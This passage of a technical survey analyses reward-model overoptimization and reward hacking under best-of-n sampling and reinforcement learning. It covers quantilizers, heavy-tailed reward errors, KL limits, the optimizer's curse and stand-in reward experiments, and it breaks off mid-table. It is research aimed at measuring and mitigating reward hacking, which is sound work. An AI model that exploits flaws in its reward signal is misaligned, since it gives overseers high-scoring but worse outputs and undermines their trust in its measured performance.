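The same rule appeared a decade earlier in AI safety research. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks actions from a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. Taylor was concerned about rare actions that score well but do great harm. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. These bounds again follow from the density ratio. If one base answer in a million is disastrous, top-quantile sampling with M = 10 returns a disastrous answer at most ten times in a million.

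*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the guarantee in terms of the learned reward's errors. If the learned reward never underrates an action and overrates the base distribution's actions by k on average, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its learned reward minus M·k. With k = 0.01 and M = 10, the loss is at most 0.1. If the learned reward can also underrate actions without limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. The only safe strategy is then to follow the base distribution unchanged.

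Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simple video games and simulations. In all three, they did better than an agent trained to maximize the flawed reward. But only one quantilizer, which imitated the top 1% of play in a hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation of the human players. In the other two tasks, including the only one where the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

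MIRI notes that quantilizers can behave poorly in repeated games, and iterative refinement also makes repeated choices. If each round draws n revisions and keeps the best, a sequence of revisions can be up to nᵏ times as likely after k rounds as it would be without selection. Five rounds of four revisions use only 20 samples but allow a ratio of 1,024. With an average error of ε = 0.05 on the answers from unselected sequences, the basic bound would be uninformative.

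### What the dispute turns on

The two papers' results don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model |
| Reward model's error | Root mean square, ε | Share of pairs misordered, d |
| Exploitation term for best-of-n | ε√n | n·d·log(1/d) |
| Tuned best-of-n | Can miss the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithm |
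| Method with a guarantee for every large n | InferenceTimePessimism | Top-quantile sampling |

A small error on one measure does not guarantee a small error on the other. If the learned reward is exactly ten times the true one, d is zero but ε is large. For the opposite case, Sriraman and Block imagine that most answers are almost equally good and that the reward model adds a tiny random error to each score. If nine answers in ten are nearly tied, the reward model misorders at least 20% of all pairs, however small ε is.

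Average reward and win rate differ most for exceptional answers. An answer better than 99% of base answers already has a win rate of 99%, and making it a thousand times more valuable adds at most one percentage point. Failing to find such an answer can therefore lower average reward a lot but win rate only a little. Sriraman and Block prove that a small d does not bound the loss of average reward when rewards are unbounded. In their example, the reward model gives a group of answers the same top score, but a small part of the group is worthless. Any method may choose the worthless answers at least as often as their share of the group, and the loss grows with the value of the other answers.

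They also show that InferenceTimePessimism's ideal distribution can have a win-rate shortfall many times that of top-quantile sampling, whatever the value of β. Each method is close to optimal by its own paper's measure. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

Win rate suits a chat product whose developers only see which of two answers people prefer. But it counts a slightly awkward answer and a dangerous one as the same loss if both are worse than the alternative. Average reward or a quantilizer's bound on expected cost is more relevant when the size of a mistake matters, as with medical advice.

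### The bounds at realistic accuracy

If a reward model misorders a quarter of typical pairs, n·d reaches 1 at n = 4, so the bound on the win rate is uninformative even without the logarithm. The guaranteed win rate, n/(n + 1) − n·d, exceeds the base model's 50% for some n only if d is below 1/12, or about 8%. For top-quantile sampling, d has to be below 1/8.

A direct calculation for n = 2 gives a less pessimistic result. An answer's win rate against the base model equals its true rank among base answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the better of two random answers gives an average win rate of 2/3. Misordering a quarter of the pairs does the most harm when those pairs are the furthest apart in rank, which means they differ by more than 1/2. These mistakes lower the average win rate by 1/6, to exactly 50%. Best-of-2 therefore beats the base model whenever the reward model misorders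 fewer than a quarter of pairs.

At larger n, a disagreement rate of 25% can be disastrous. A reward model with that rate could place the worst 15% of answers above all the others while ranking everything else correctly. Best-of-16 would then return one of these bad answers 92% of the time.

In worst-case constructions, the errors fall where they do the most damage. A reward model's average error doesn't rule this out, but real errors may be spread more evenly or may mostly involve pairs of nearly equal quality. The answer-length example, where the reward model misorders only 0.02% of pairs, lies between these extremes. At n = 100, the bound guarantees a win rate of 97%, and the actual win rate is 98%. At n = 10,000, the bound is uninformative, although the actual win rate is still 86%.

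The bounds apply to one prompt at a time. A reward model with a low average disagreement rate across many prompts may have a high rate on some of them, and the same n would be riskier on those prompts.

The measured disagreement rate also includes mistakes by the annotators. In the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator chooses the answer that scores 1 point lower 27% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with many labels. If annotators mislabel a share f of pairs at random and the reward model truly misorders a share d, the measured disagreement is

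d(1 − f) + (1 − d)f

With a measured rate of 25% and f = 20%, the true rate is about 8%, and n·d reaches 1 at n = 12 instead of 4. With f = 25%, the reward model could be perfect. But if annotators share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, the reward model can learn it from their labels. Its scores and the labels are then both wrong on the same pairs, so the measured rate may be lower than the true one.

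## Theorems and calculations on the shape of the reward error

Two reward models can have the same root-mean-square error and very different turning points, because best-of-n depends on where in the ranking the errors fall. Suppose a reward model scores every answer perfectly except for one in a thousand. The other answers' true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The faulty answers have a true reward of 0, the same as an average answer, but the reward model scores them 10, far above everything else.

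Let δ be the share of faulty answers and m_n the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. If none of the n draws is faulty, which has probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, best-of-n returns the best of them. Otherwise it returns a worthless one. The expected true reward is therefore

V(n) = (1 − δ)ⁿ × m_n

This gives 0.990 × 1.54 = 1.52 standard deviations at n = 10, 0.905 × 2.51 = 2.27 at n = 100 and 0.368 × 3.24 = 1.19 at n = 1,000. The peak is about 2.28, near n = 130.

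The reward model's root-mean-square error is √(0.001 × 10²) = 0.316. A reward model that gives one worthless answer in 100,000 a score of 100 has the same error, and so does one that adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.316 to every score. The table shows the expected true reward for all three.

| n | 1 in 1,000 faulty | 1 in 100,000 faulty | Noise on every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
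| 10 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 2.51 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 3.21 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 3.49 | 3.67 |

With one faulty answer in 100,000, the turning point moves to about n = 6,700. With noise alone there is no turning point.

### True reward at each rank

Only the order of the scores affects which answer best-of-n returns, so a faulty score of 10 does as much damage as a faulty score of 100. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, therefore describe a reward model by a curve Q(u), the average true reward of base answers at rank u, where 0 is the bottom of the ranking and 1 is the top. As before, the winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), so

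V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

In the first example, Q rises until u = 0.999 and then drops to 0. The benefit of one more sample is

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

Here uⁿ is the chance that the first n answers all rank below u, and 1 − u is the chance that the next one ranks above it. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of a 101st sample depends mostly on whether true reward rises or falls around the 99th percentile.

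Testing best-of-n at small n can miss a reward model's errors on the answers it scores highest. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models have the same curve except in the top fraction δ of answers, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. With δ = 0.001 and n = 10, the difference is at most 1% of that range, even if every answer in the top thousandth is worthless.

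### At most one turning point?

Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward under best-of-n is either monotone in n or has exactly one interior extremum. So as n grows, the expected true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

| Pattern | At small n, more samples | At large n, more samples |
|---|---|---|
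| Monotonic improvement | help | help |
| Reward hacking | help | hurt |
| Reward grokking | hurt | help |
| Immediate decline | hurt | hurt |

The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, because steady improvement is one of the four patterns and the theorem does not rule it out for a given reward model. A decline at large n requires true reward to fall towards the top of the ranking.

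The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers below the 50th percentile by score and for those between the 95th and 99.5th, and 0 for all others. Then

V(n) = 0.5ⁿ + 0.995ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ

This falls from 0.55 at n = 1 to 0.23 at n = 4, rises to 0.70 at n = 50, and then falls towards 0, so it has two interior extrema. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

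Gui and colleagues prove a correct version of the claim, in which V(n) has no more extrema than Q(u). An engineer who knew that Q only rises and then falls could therefore stop at the first decline in V, because V would have at most one extremum and could not rise again. In the example with two extrema, the same rule would stop at n = 1 and miss the peak at n = 50.

### Light and heavy tails

When the error is independent of quality, the outcome at large n depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, and a light tail otherwise. A standard normal error, which has a light tail, exceeds 5 with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10 with probability below 10⁻²³. A heavy-tailed error whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ exceeds 5 with probability 0.008 and 10 with probability 0.001.

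Suppose half of the base model's answers are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The score is the true reward plus an independent error. An answer that scores s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s, so the ratio of right to wrong answers at that score is the error's density at s − 1 divided by its density at s.

| Error | Share right at a score of 5 | Share right at a score of 20 |
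|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 98.9% | almost 100% |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential), scale 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Density falling as 1/x⁴ | 71% | 55% |

A higher score is always better evidence of a high true reward when errors are normal, but with Laplace errors the evidence stops improving. With power-law errors, an extreme score is eventually no evidence, because an error of 20 is almost as likely as one of 19. Gui and colleagues prove that, in general, when true rewards are bounded, best-of-n approaches the best possible reward with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the base model's average with heavy-tailed errors.

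The return may require a very large n. In their simulations, errors from Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom made the true reward decline within 512 samples. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at 512 samples, although this tail is also heavy, so the true reward must eventually decline.

### When a KL limit fails

During reinforcement learning, developers usually penalize KL divergence from the base model to keep the trained model's outputs where the reward model is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward model's error has a heavy tail.

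Suppose an answer from the base model has a learned reward above t with probability 1/t³, so rewards above a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose also that training makes the model give such answers once in 100,000 tries and otherwise leaves its behavior unchanged. Their learned reward averages 1.5 million, so the model's average learned reward rises by 15. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. The true reward barely moves, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 are unaffected. Choosing a higher threshold can make the divergence as small and the gain in learned reward as large as one likes.

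This result requires that the learned reward have a heavy tail under the base model and the true reward a light one, but the error need not be independent of quality. It proves only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. Best-of-n would need at least 10¹³ samples to do the same, because the model in the example makes some answers 10¹³ times more likely.

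Two of their other theorems are closer to best-of-n. They describe how the average true reward of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. Both assume that error and quality are independent.

- If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward returns to that of the base model.
- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

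The guarantee for light tails applies only as n goes to infinity. Suppose the fault in the opening example adds 10 points to one answer in a thousand regardless of quality, so that the error is bounded and independent. The true reward still falls from about 2.3 near n = 130 to 1.4 at n = 1,000. At n = 10,000, about ten answers are faulty, and the search returns the best of them, with a quality of about 1.5. The true reward doesn't reach 2.5 until around n = 100,000.

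Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of real reward models. Scores from Starling 7B on 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base model. That model's average score would be less than 0.03 higher. Neither result suggests a heavy tail, though they could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

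### Errors that depend on quality

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true reward should improve steadily in the long run. Gao and colleagues instead saw it rise and then fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and quality are not independent.

Requiring the reward model to be right on average at every level of quality isn't enough to fix this. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, answers with quality between −1 and 1 are scored with a normal error of standard deviation 2, and the rest are scored without error. Almost all the highest scores go to answers from the middle group, so the selected answer's quality ends up no higher than 1, although quality has no upper limit. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can do worse than a random choice, even with normal errors, if the errors vary most for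 the worst answers.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for the case where answers are right or wrong and both groups have normal scores. Right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w. Best-of-n first improves and then declines if right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. The best wrong score catches up with the best right score at roughly

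n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. The formula gives the point where the two maxima cross, not the exact peak of the true reward, but a modest difference in spread still matters a great deal. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs and found that wrong answers often had the larger variance.

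Dependence between the goal and the error can reverse the usual effect of tail weight. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which a lighter-tailed error makes the goal fall faster as the measure rises.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the overstatement in a selected score the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their main examples. If three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard normal error, the highest estimate overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average overstatement is 1.54.

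Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than the paper first reported. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, an analyst picks the best one 73% of the time. The paper put the expected disappointment at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised it to 0.54 after a reader found an error in the simulation.

If the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as the option's true value. That estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best option, which is correct on average, and the truly best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one.

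Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each option's estimate with its posterior mean E[r*_i | D], the average true value of option i given all the evidence D, and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. Because D also determines which option is chosen, the chosen option's expected true value given D equals its posterior mean. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for any number of options.

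When quality and error are independent and normal, the posterior mean is a shrunken score. In the earlier example with independent noise, the best of 100 scores shrinks from 3.55 to 1.77. If every score has the same error variance, searching on the posterior mean returns the same answer with a more accurate estimate of its quality. In the one-in-a-thousand example, where some scores are less reliable than others, the correct posterior mean for a score of 10 is 0, so the search would pass over the faulty answers and the true reward would never fall.

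The posterior mean is correct only if the analyst has the right distributions of quality among the options and of errors at every score that might win. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get these distributions. If they are wrong, the disappointment returns. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 1 but the analyst assumes 0.5, a score of 3.55 shrinks only to 2.84, still far above the average true quality of 1.77.

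Reward models do not meet these requirements. Bradley–Terry training doesn't estimate the distribution of quality for a particular prompt, so it provides no mean to shrink unusual scores towards. Good calibration on ordinary data would not solve the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which treatments are randomly assigned and the model is accurate, stable and calibrated. The model is a straight line, so it recommends the treatment at the end of the range, where data are sparse and the actual benefit is zero. It can overstate that benefit by an arbitrarily large amount. For best-of-1,000, a developer would need to know the average true reward among the top thousandth of answers, but an ordinary sample of labelled answers contains almost none of these.

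### Best-of-Tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose a method that needs no labels. It looks at the highest scores for each prompt and adjusts how strongly to favour them. It assumes scores between 0 and 1, and works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and sort their scores, r₍₁₎ ≥ r₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ r₍N₎.
2. Estimate how the scores crowd towards the maximum with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails: κ = the average over the top K answers of log((1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍i₎)).
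3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a fixed constant. This lies between 1 and 2.
4. Give each answer the weight [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α−1)), where λ is a fixed temperature, and pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r/λ), which strongly favours high scores. At α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ, which grows only linearly, like the weights in InferenceTimePessimism. Unlike that algorithm's ideal distribution, this weight has no cutoff, so even the worst answer can be selected.

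Suppose the three highest scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, with K = 2, κ₀ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. The gaps to the maximum are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, so κ = (log 4 + log 2)/2 = 1.04 and α = 1.91. The answer scoring 0.95 is then 1.18 times as likely to be selected as the one scoring 0.80, compared with 4.5 times as likely under exponential weights.

Hsu and colleagues justify the adjustment with an upper bound on regret. The bound is a term for the finite number of samples, plus the average error ε times a measure of how uneven the weights are, minus the gain in learned reward. If many answers score near the maximum, strong weighting adds little gain and the error term matters more, so the bound supports weaker weighting. If high scores are rare, exponential weights gain more. The rule for α adjusts the weighting in the same direction, but Hsu and colleagues describe its exact form as a heuristic.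 They also warn that the Hill estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples and misleading when the scores form several clusters.

Their "heavy tail" means that many answers score near the maximum, not that large errors are common. The bound takes ε as a given constant and the method never estimates it, so κ measures how crowded the top scores are, whether or not those scores are correct.

### What the scores can reveal about the errors

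Scores alone can't identify the errors. Suppose that in the opening example, the one answer in a thousand with a score of 10 really is that good. The distribution of scores is the same, so any rule that uses only the scores will treat the two cases alike. But best-of-1,000 will usually return an extraordinary answer in this case and a worthless one in the original.

With an added assumption, the scores carry some information about the errors. Kwa and colleagues regard light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors would need a second heavy tail to cancel them for the scores to look light-tailed. But light-tailed errors can still cause a decline if they depend on quality. Yano and colleagues show that heavy-tailed scores can be harmless if the tail comes from correct answers.

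Yano and colleagues use an assumption of this kind to estimate n* without labels. They fit two normal distributions to a prompt's scores, treat the group with the higher mean as the right answers, and stop sampling at the estimated n* if the other group's scores vary more. If the reward model prefers wrong answers on average, the rule labels the two groups incorrectly.

Gui and colleagues compared predictors that require labels with predictors that don't, using 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. They split each combination's data in two and asked which of the 130 halves would benefit from a lower n. Only nine clearly did. The average true reward among the top eighth of answers, measured on the other half of the data, ranked a case that would benefit above one that wouldn't 98% of the time. Ordinary accuracy at ranking answers, which also requires labels, did so 97% of the time.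 The spread of the top scores, which requires no labels, did so 36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The interval for that figure runs from 13% to 59% because there were so few positive cases. Gui and colleagues did not test Best-of-Tails itself, because their data lacked the normalized scores it requires.

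## Experiments that use a second reward model as the true reward

To find out where a reward model goes wrong, researchers need the true reward of the answers it scores highest, and they need it for a very large number of answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, evaluated 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, over a million in all. A person judging one answer a minute for eight hours a day would need six years, and the study used another reward model as the judge instead. Nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization did the same, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025).

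### The stand-in design

The experiments follow the same plan:

1. Take a large reward model and treat its scores as the true reward. Most papers call it the "gold" reward model. "Stand-in" is a more cautious name, because it can be wrong too.
2. Have the base model write pairs of answers, and mark the answer in each pair that the stand-in scores higher.
3. Train a smaller reward model on these comparisons. Its score is the learned reward.
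4. Draw a large pool of answers to new prompts and score every answer with both models.
5. For each n, calculate the average stand-in score of the answer that best-of-n would return.

Step 5 can reuse one pool of N answers for every n. If the pool is sorted from lowest to highest learned reward, the answer in position i has probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) of being the best of n random answers from the pool, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a pool of four and n = 2, the probabilities from bottom to top are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Weighting the stand-in's scores by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate for every n. The estimate is less stable at the largest n. When n equals N, all the weight is on one answer per prompt, so with a million scores on 128 prompts, the estimate uses only 128 of them.

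Gao and colleagues introduced the design in 2022. Their stand-in for the true reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The base model had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments.

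### The curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of search by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the stand-in's average score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain over an average answer from the base model. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so α is the rate of gain at the start and β controls how quickly further search reduces it. The slope reaches zero at d = α/(2β), the turning point, where the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score, but it is the peak's position.) At twice that distance, R is back to zero.

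If α is four times β, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147. The table shows the rest of this curve.

| n | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 39% |
| 6 | 0.98 | 74% |
| 20 | 1.43 | 92% |
| 147 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 95% |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0% |

On this curve, any n from about 17 to 2,700 gives at least 90% of the peak gain, so a developer loses little by missing the peak within that range. Locating the peak itself is much harder because it falls at roughly n = exp(d² + 1), which is about 6 samples for a peak at d = 1, 147 at d = 2 and 22,000 at d = 3. A 50% error in the estimate of α/β can therefore move the estimated peak from 147 samples to 22,000.

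Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new scores well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they could not have adjusted the formula to match.

The curve is an average over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the search returned "A sponge", which the stand-in scored at 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it returned a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000, it returned an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which scored 0.55.

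### Why the gain starts as a square root

A short calculation explains the first term of the curve. Suppose a search multiplies each answer's probability by exp(s·z), where z is the learned reward scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For small s, the average true reward rises by s times the covariance of true reward and z, while the KL divergence is about s²/2. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

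Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, also derive the next term, which is proportional to the KL divergence itself, so their formula has the same shape as Gao and colleagues'. They tested the prediction on people's ratings of summaries instead of a second reward model's scores. They estimated the two coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. At a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, the average gain was 0.215 and the prediction was off by 0.017 on average.

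But their main test went only to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 sampling moves 0.19 nats from the original model. Choi and colleagues also warn that a negative second coefficient means only that the gain is levelling off, not that it will eventually become a loss. The human ratings therefore support the beginning of the curve, but the evidence for the decline comes from stand-ins for human raters.

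In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in for the true reward and drawing up to 12,500 samples per prompt. They found the decline in the stand-in's score under best-of-n hard to see until they mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons, a rate they chose to match typical disagreement among human annotators. With clean labels, the decline may begin only after more samples than anyone would draw. Stand-ins normally provide clean labels, so experiments that use them without adding noise may make best-of-n look safer than it is with human data.

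A high learned reward did not indicate a good result in these experiments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with n up to 405. The answers selected by the ordinary Bradley–Terry model had the highest learned scores of the three, but the lowest scores from the model standing in for the true reward.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

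For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to start reducing it. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n reached 8.4 nats, while some reinforcement learning runs went past 150. The two figures come from different estimates of the divergence, but best-of-n would need about 10⁶⁵ samples to reach 150 nats.

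Best-of-n changes an answer's probability only according to its score. Two answers with the same score keep the same relative probability, so none of the KL divergence comes from changes unrelated to the reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, which can also alter features of the answers that don't affect their scores. If a model that used ten opening phrases equally often starts using only one of them, the divergence rises by log 10, or 2.3 nats, even if the answers are no better or worse. A KL limit that is safe for reinforcement learning could therefore be far too loose for best-of-n.

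Gao and colleagues found the two methods more alike when they plotted the true reward against the learned reward. Reinforcement learning first showed a larger gap between the two rewards, but then reached a higher peak true reward. A penalty on KL divergence during training affected the true reward in the same way as stopping earlier and did not measurably improve it at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

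The exact formula is less certain than the general shape. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the true reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, but the quadratic in d used for best-of-n had a similar error.

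### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues held the base model and the data fixed and found that α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly as the logarithm of its parameter count. As the reward model grew, β fell and the true reward peaked later and higher.

Enlarging the reward model can continue to help even after it is larger than the model it judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories using feedback from judges of various sizes, then measured the results with a 32-billion-parameter stand-in for the true reward. With judges that gave only a verdict, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion one raised a 4-billion-parameter writer's rating from 1,467 to 1,630 on an Elo scale, which rates models by their wins in paired comparisons. Among judges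 that wrote out their reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter judge gave slightly better results than the 14-billion one.

More comparisons helped too, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the score that the stand-in for the true reward gave after search, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Validation loss followed the same pattern. It was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000, compared with 0.693 for random guessing.

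Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with the same validation loss might be equally robust to search, whatever their sizes and amounts of data, and found weak evidence for this. Later results are evidence against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), working in a similar setting, report in their slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that reward models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest validation loss showed no decline under best-of-n, while some with lower losses showed a decline. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a judge that agreed with the stand-in on 79.2% of test pairs was better for training than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3%.

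The size of the base model mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from search, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This suggests a limit on n might carry over from one base model to a larger one, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. When Raychev and colleagues trained writers against reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because it comes from training and is measured in steps instead of KL divergence.

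### How much search M comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues asked how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They first answered this for a simplified version of the problem.

Imagine a very large collection of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability a. The dataset compares M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of their rewards or of the prompt to come. The base model picks a relevant answer without knowing anything about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. A search picks after seeing the comparisons, and its KL divergence from the base model is at most K on average. Then, however the search uses the data,

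gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2aM)})

The proof treats the two limits separately. The limit from K needs an inequality that holds for any function f and any distributions q and p:

average of f under q ≤ KL(q ‖ p) + log(average of e^f under p)

The proof starts by moving the KL term to the left, which makes the left side the average of log(e^f · p/q) under q. The logarithm is concave, so this is at most the logarithm of the average of e^f · p/q under q. That average equals the average of e^f under p.

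Now let q describe the rewards, the comparisons and the search's choice together, and let p describe the same things with the base model choosing. The two differ only in the choice, so their divergence is at most K. Take f to be t times the chosen answer's reward minus μ, for some t > 0. Under the base model the chosen reward is normal, so the average of e^f is exp(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

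gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This limit is fairly tight. For best-of-100 it is 2.69σ, while a perfect reward model would gain 2.51σ.

The limit from M follows from counting answers:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average.
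2. The gain is therefore at most the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of reward minus μ among the compared answers that are relevant to the prompt, or zero if that is larger. On average, there are at most 2aM such answers.
3. e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over those answers, so its average is at most 1 + 2aM·exp(t²σ²/2), which is no more than (1 + 2aM)·exp(t²σ²/2).
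4. The exponential is convex, so t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of this. Dividing by t gives log(1 + 2aM)/t + tσ²/2. The same choice of t as before, with log(1 + 2aM) in place of K, gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2aM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a search can come close to this ceiling. If the dataset includes a comparison of every pair among √(2M) answers, those comparisons give a full ranking, and picking the highest-ranked relevant answers achieves a gain of the same order. The logarithm then contains a√(2M) instead of 1 + 2aM, and noisy labels change only the constants.

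### What the law means for n

The ceiling stops rising with the KL budget K once K reaches log(1 + 2aM), where aM is the effective number of comparisons for a prompt. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow like log(aM). For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to aM.

The rule describes how n should grow but doesn't give its value. Nobody knows a, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts generalize to others. Suppose a is 0.01 and M is 300,000. If the budget is log(1 + 2aM), n is about 16,300. If it is log(a√(2M)), the amount the construction can certainly use, n is only 20.

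Their experiments tested how the peak gain depends on M. A 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama stood in for the true reward, and the learned rewards came from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. The peak gain was the highest average gain at any n up to 8,192. The table shows how well four formulas fitted the results for the smallest reward model with clean labels. The last column uses each formula to extrapolate how many comparisons it would take to repeat the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

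| Peak gain grows in line with | Fit (R²) | Comparisons to repeat the improvement |
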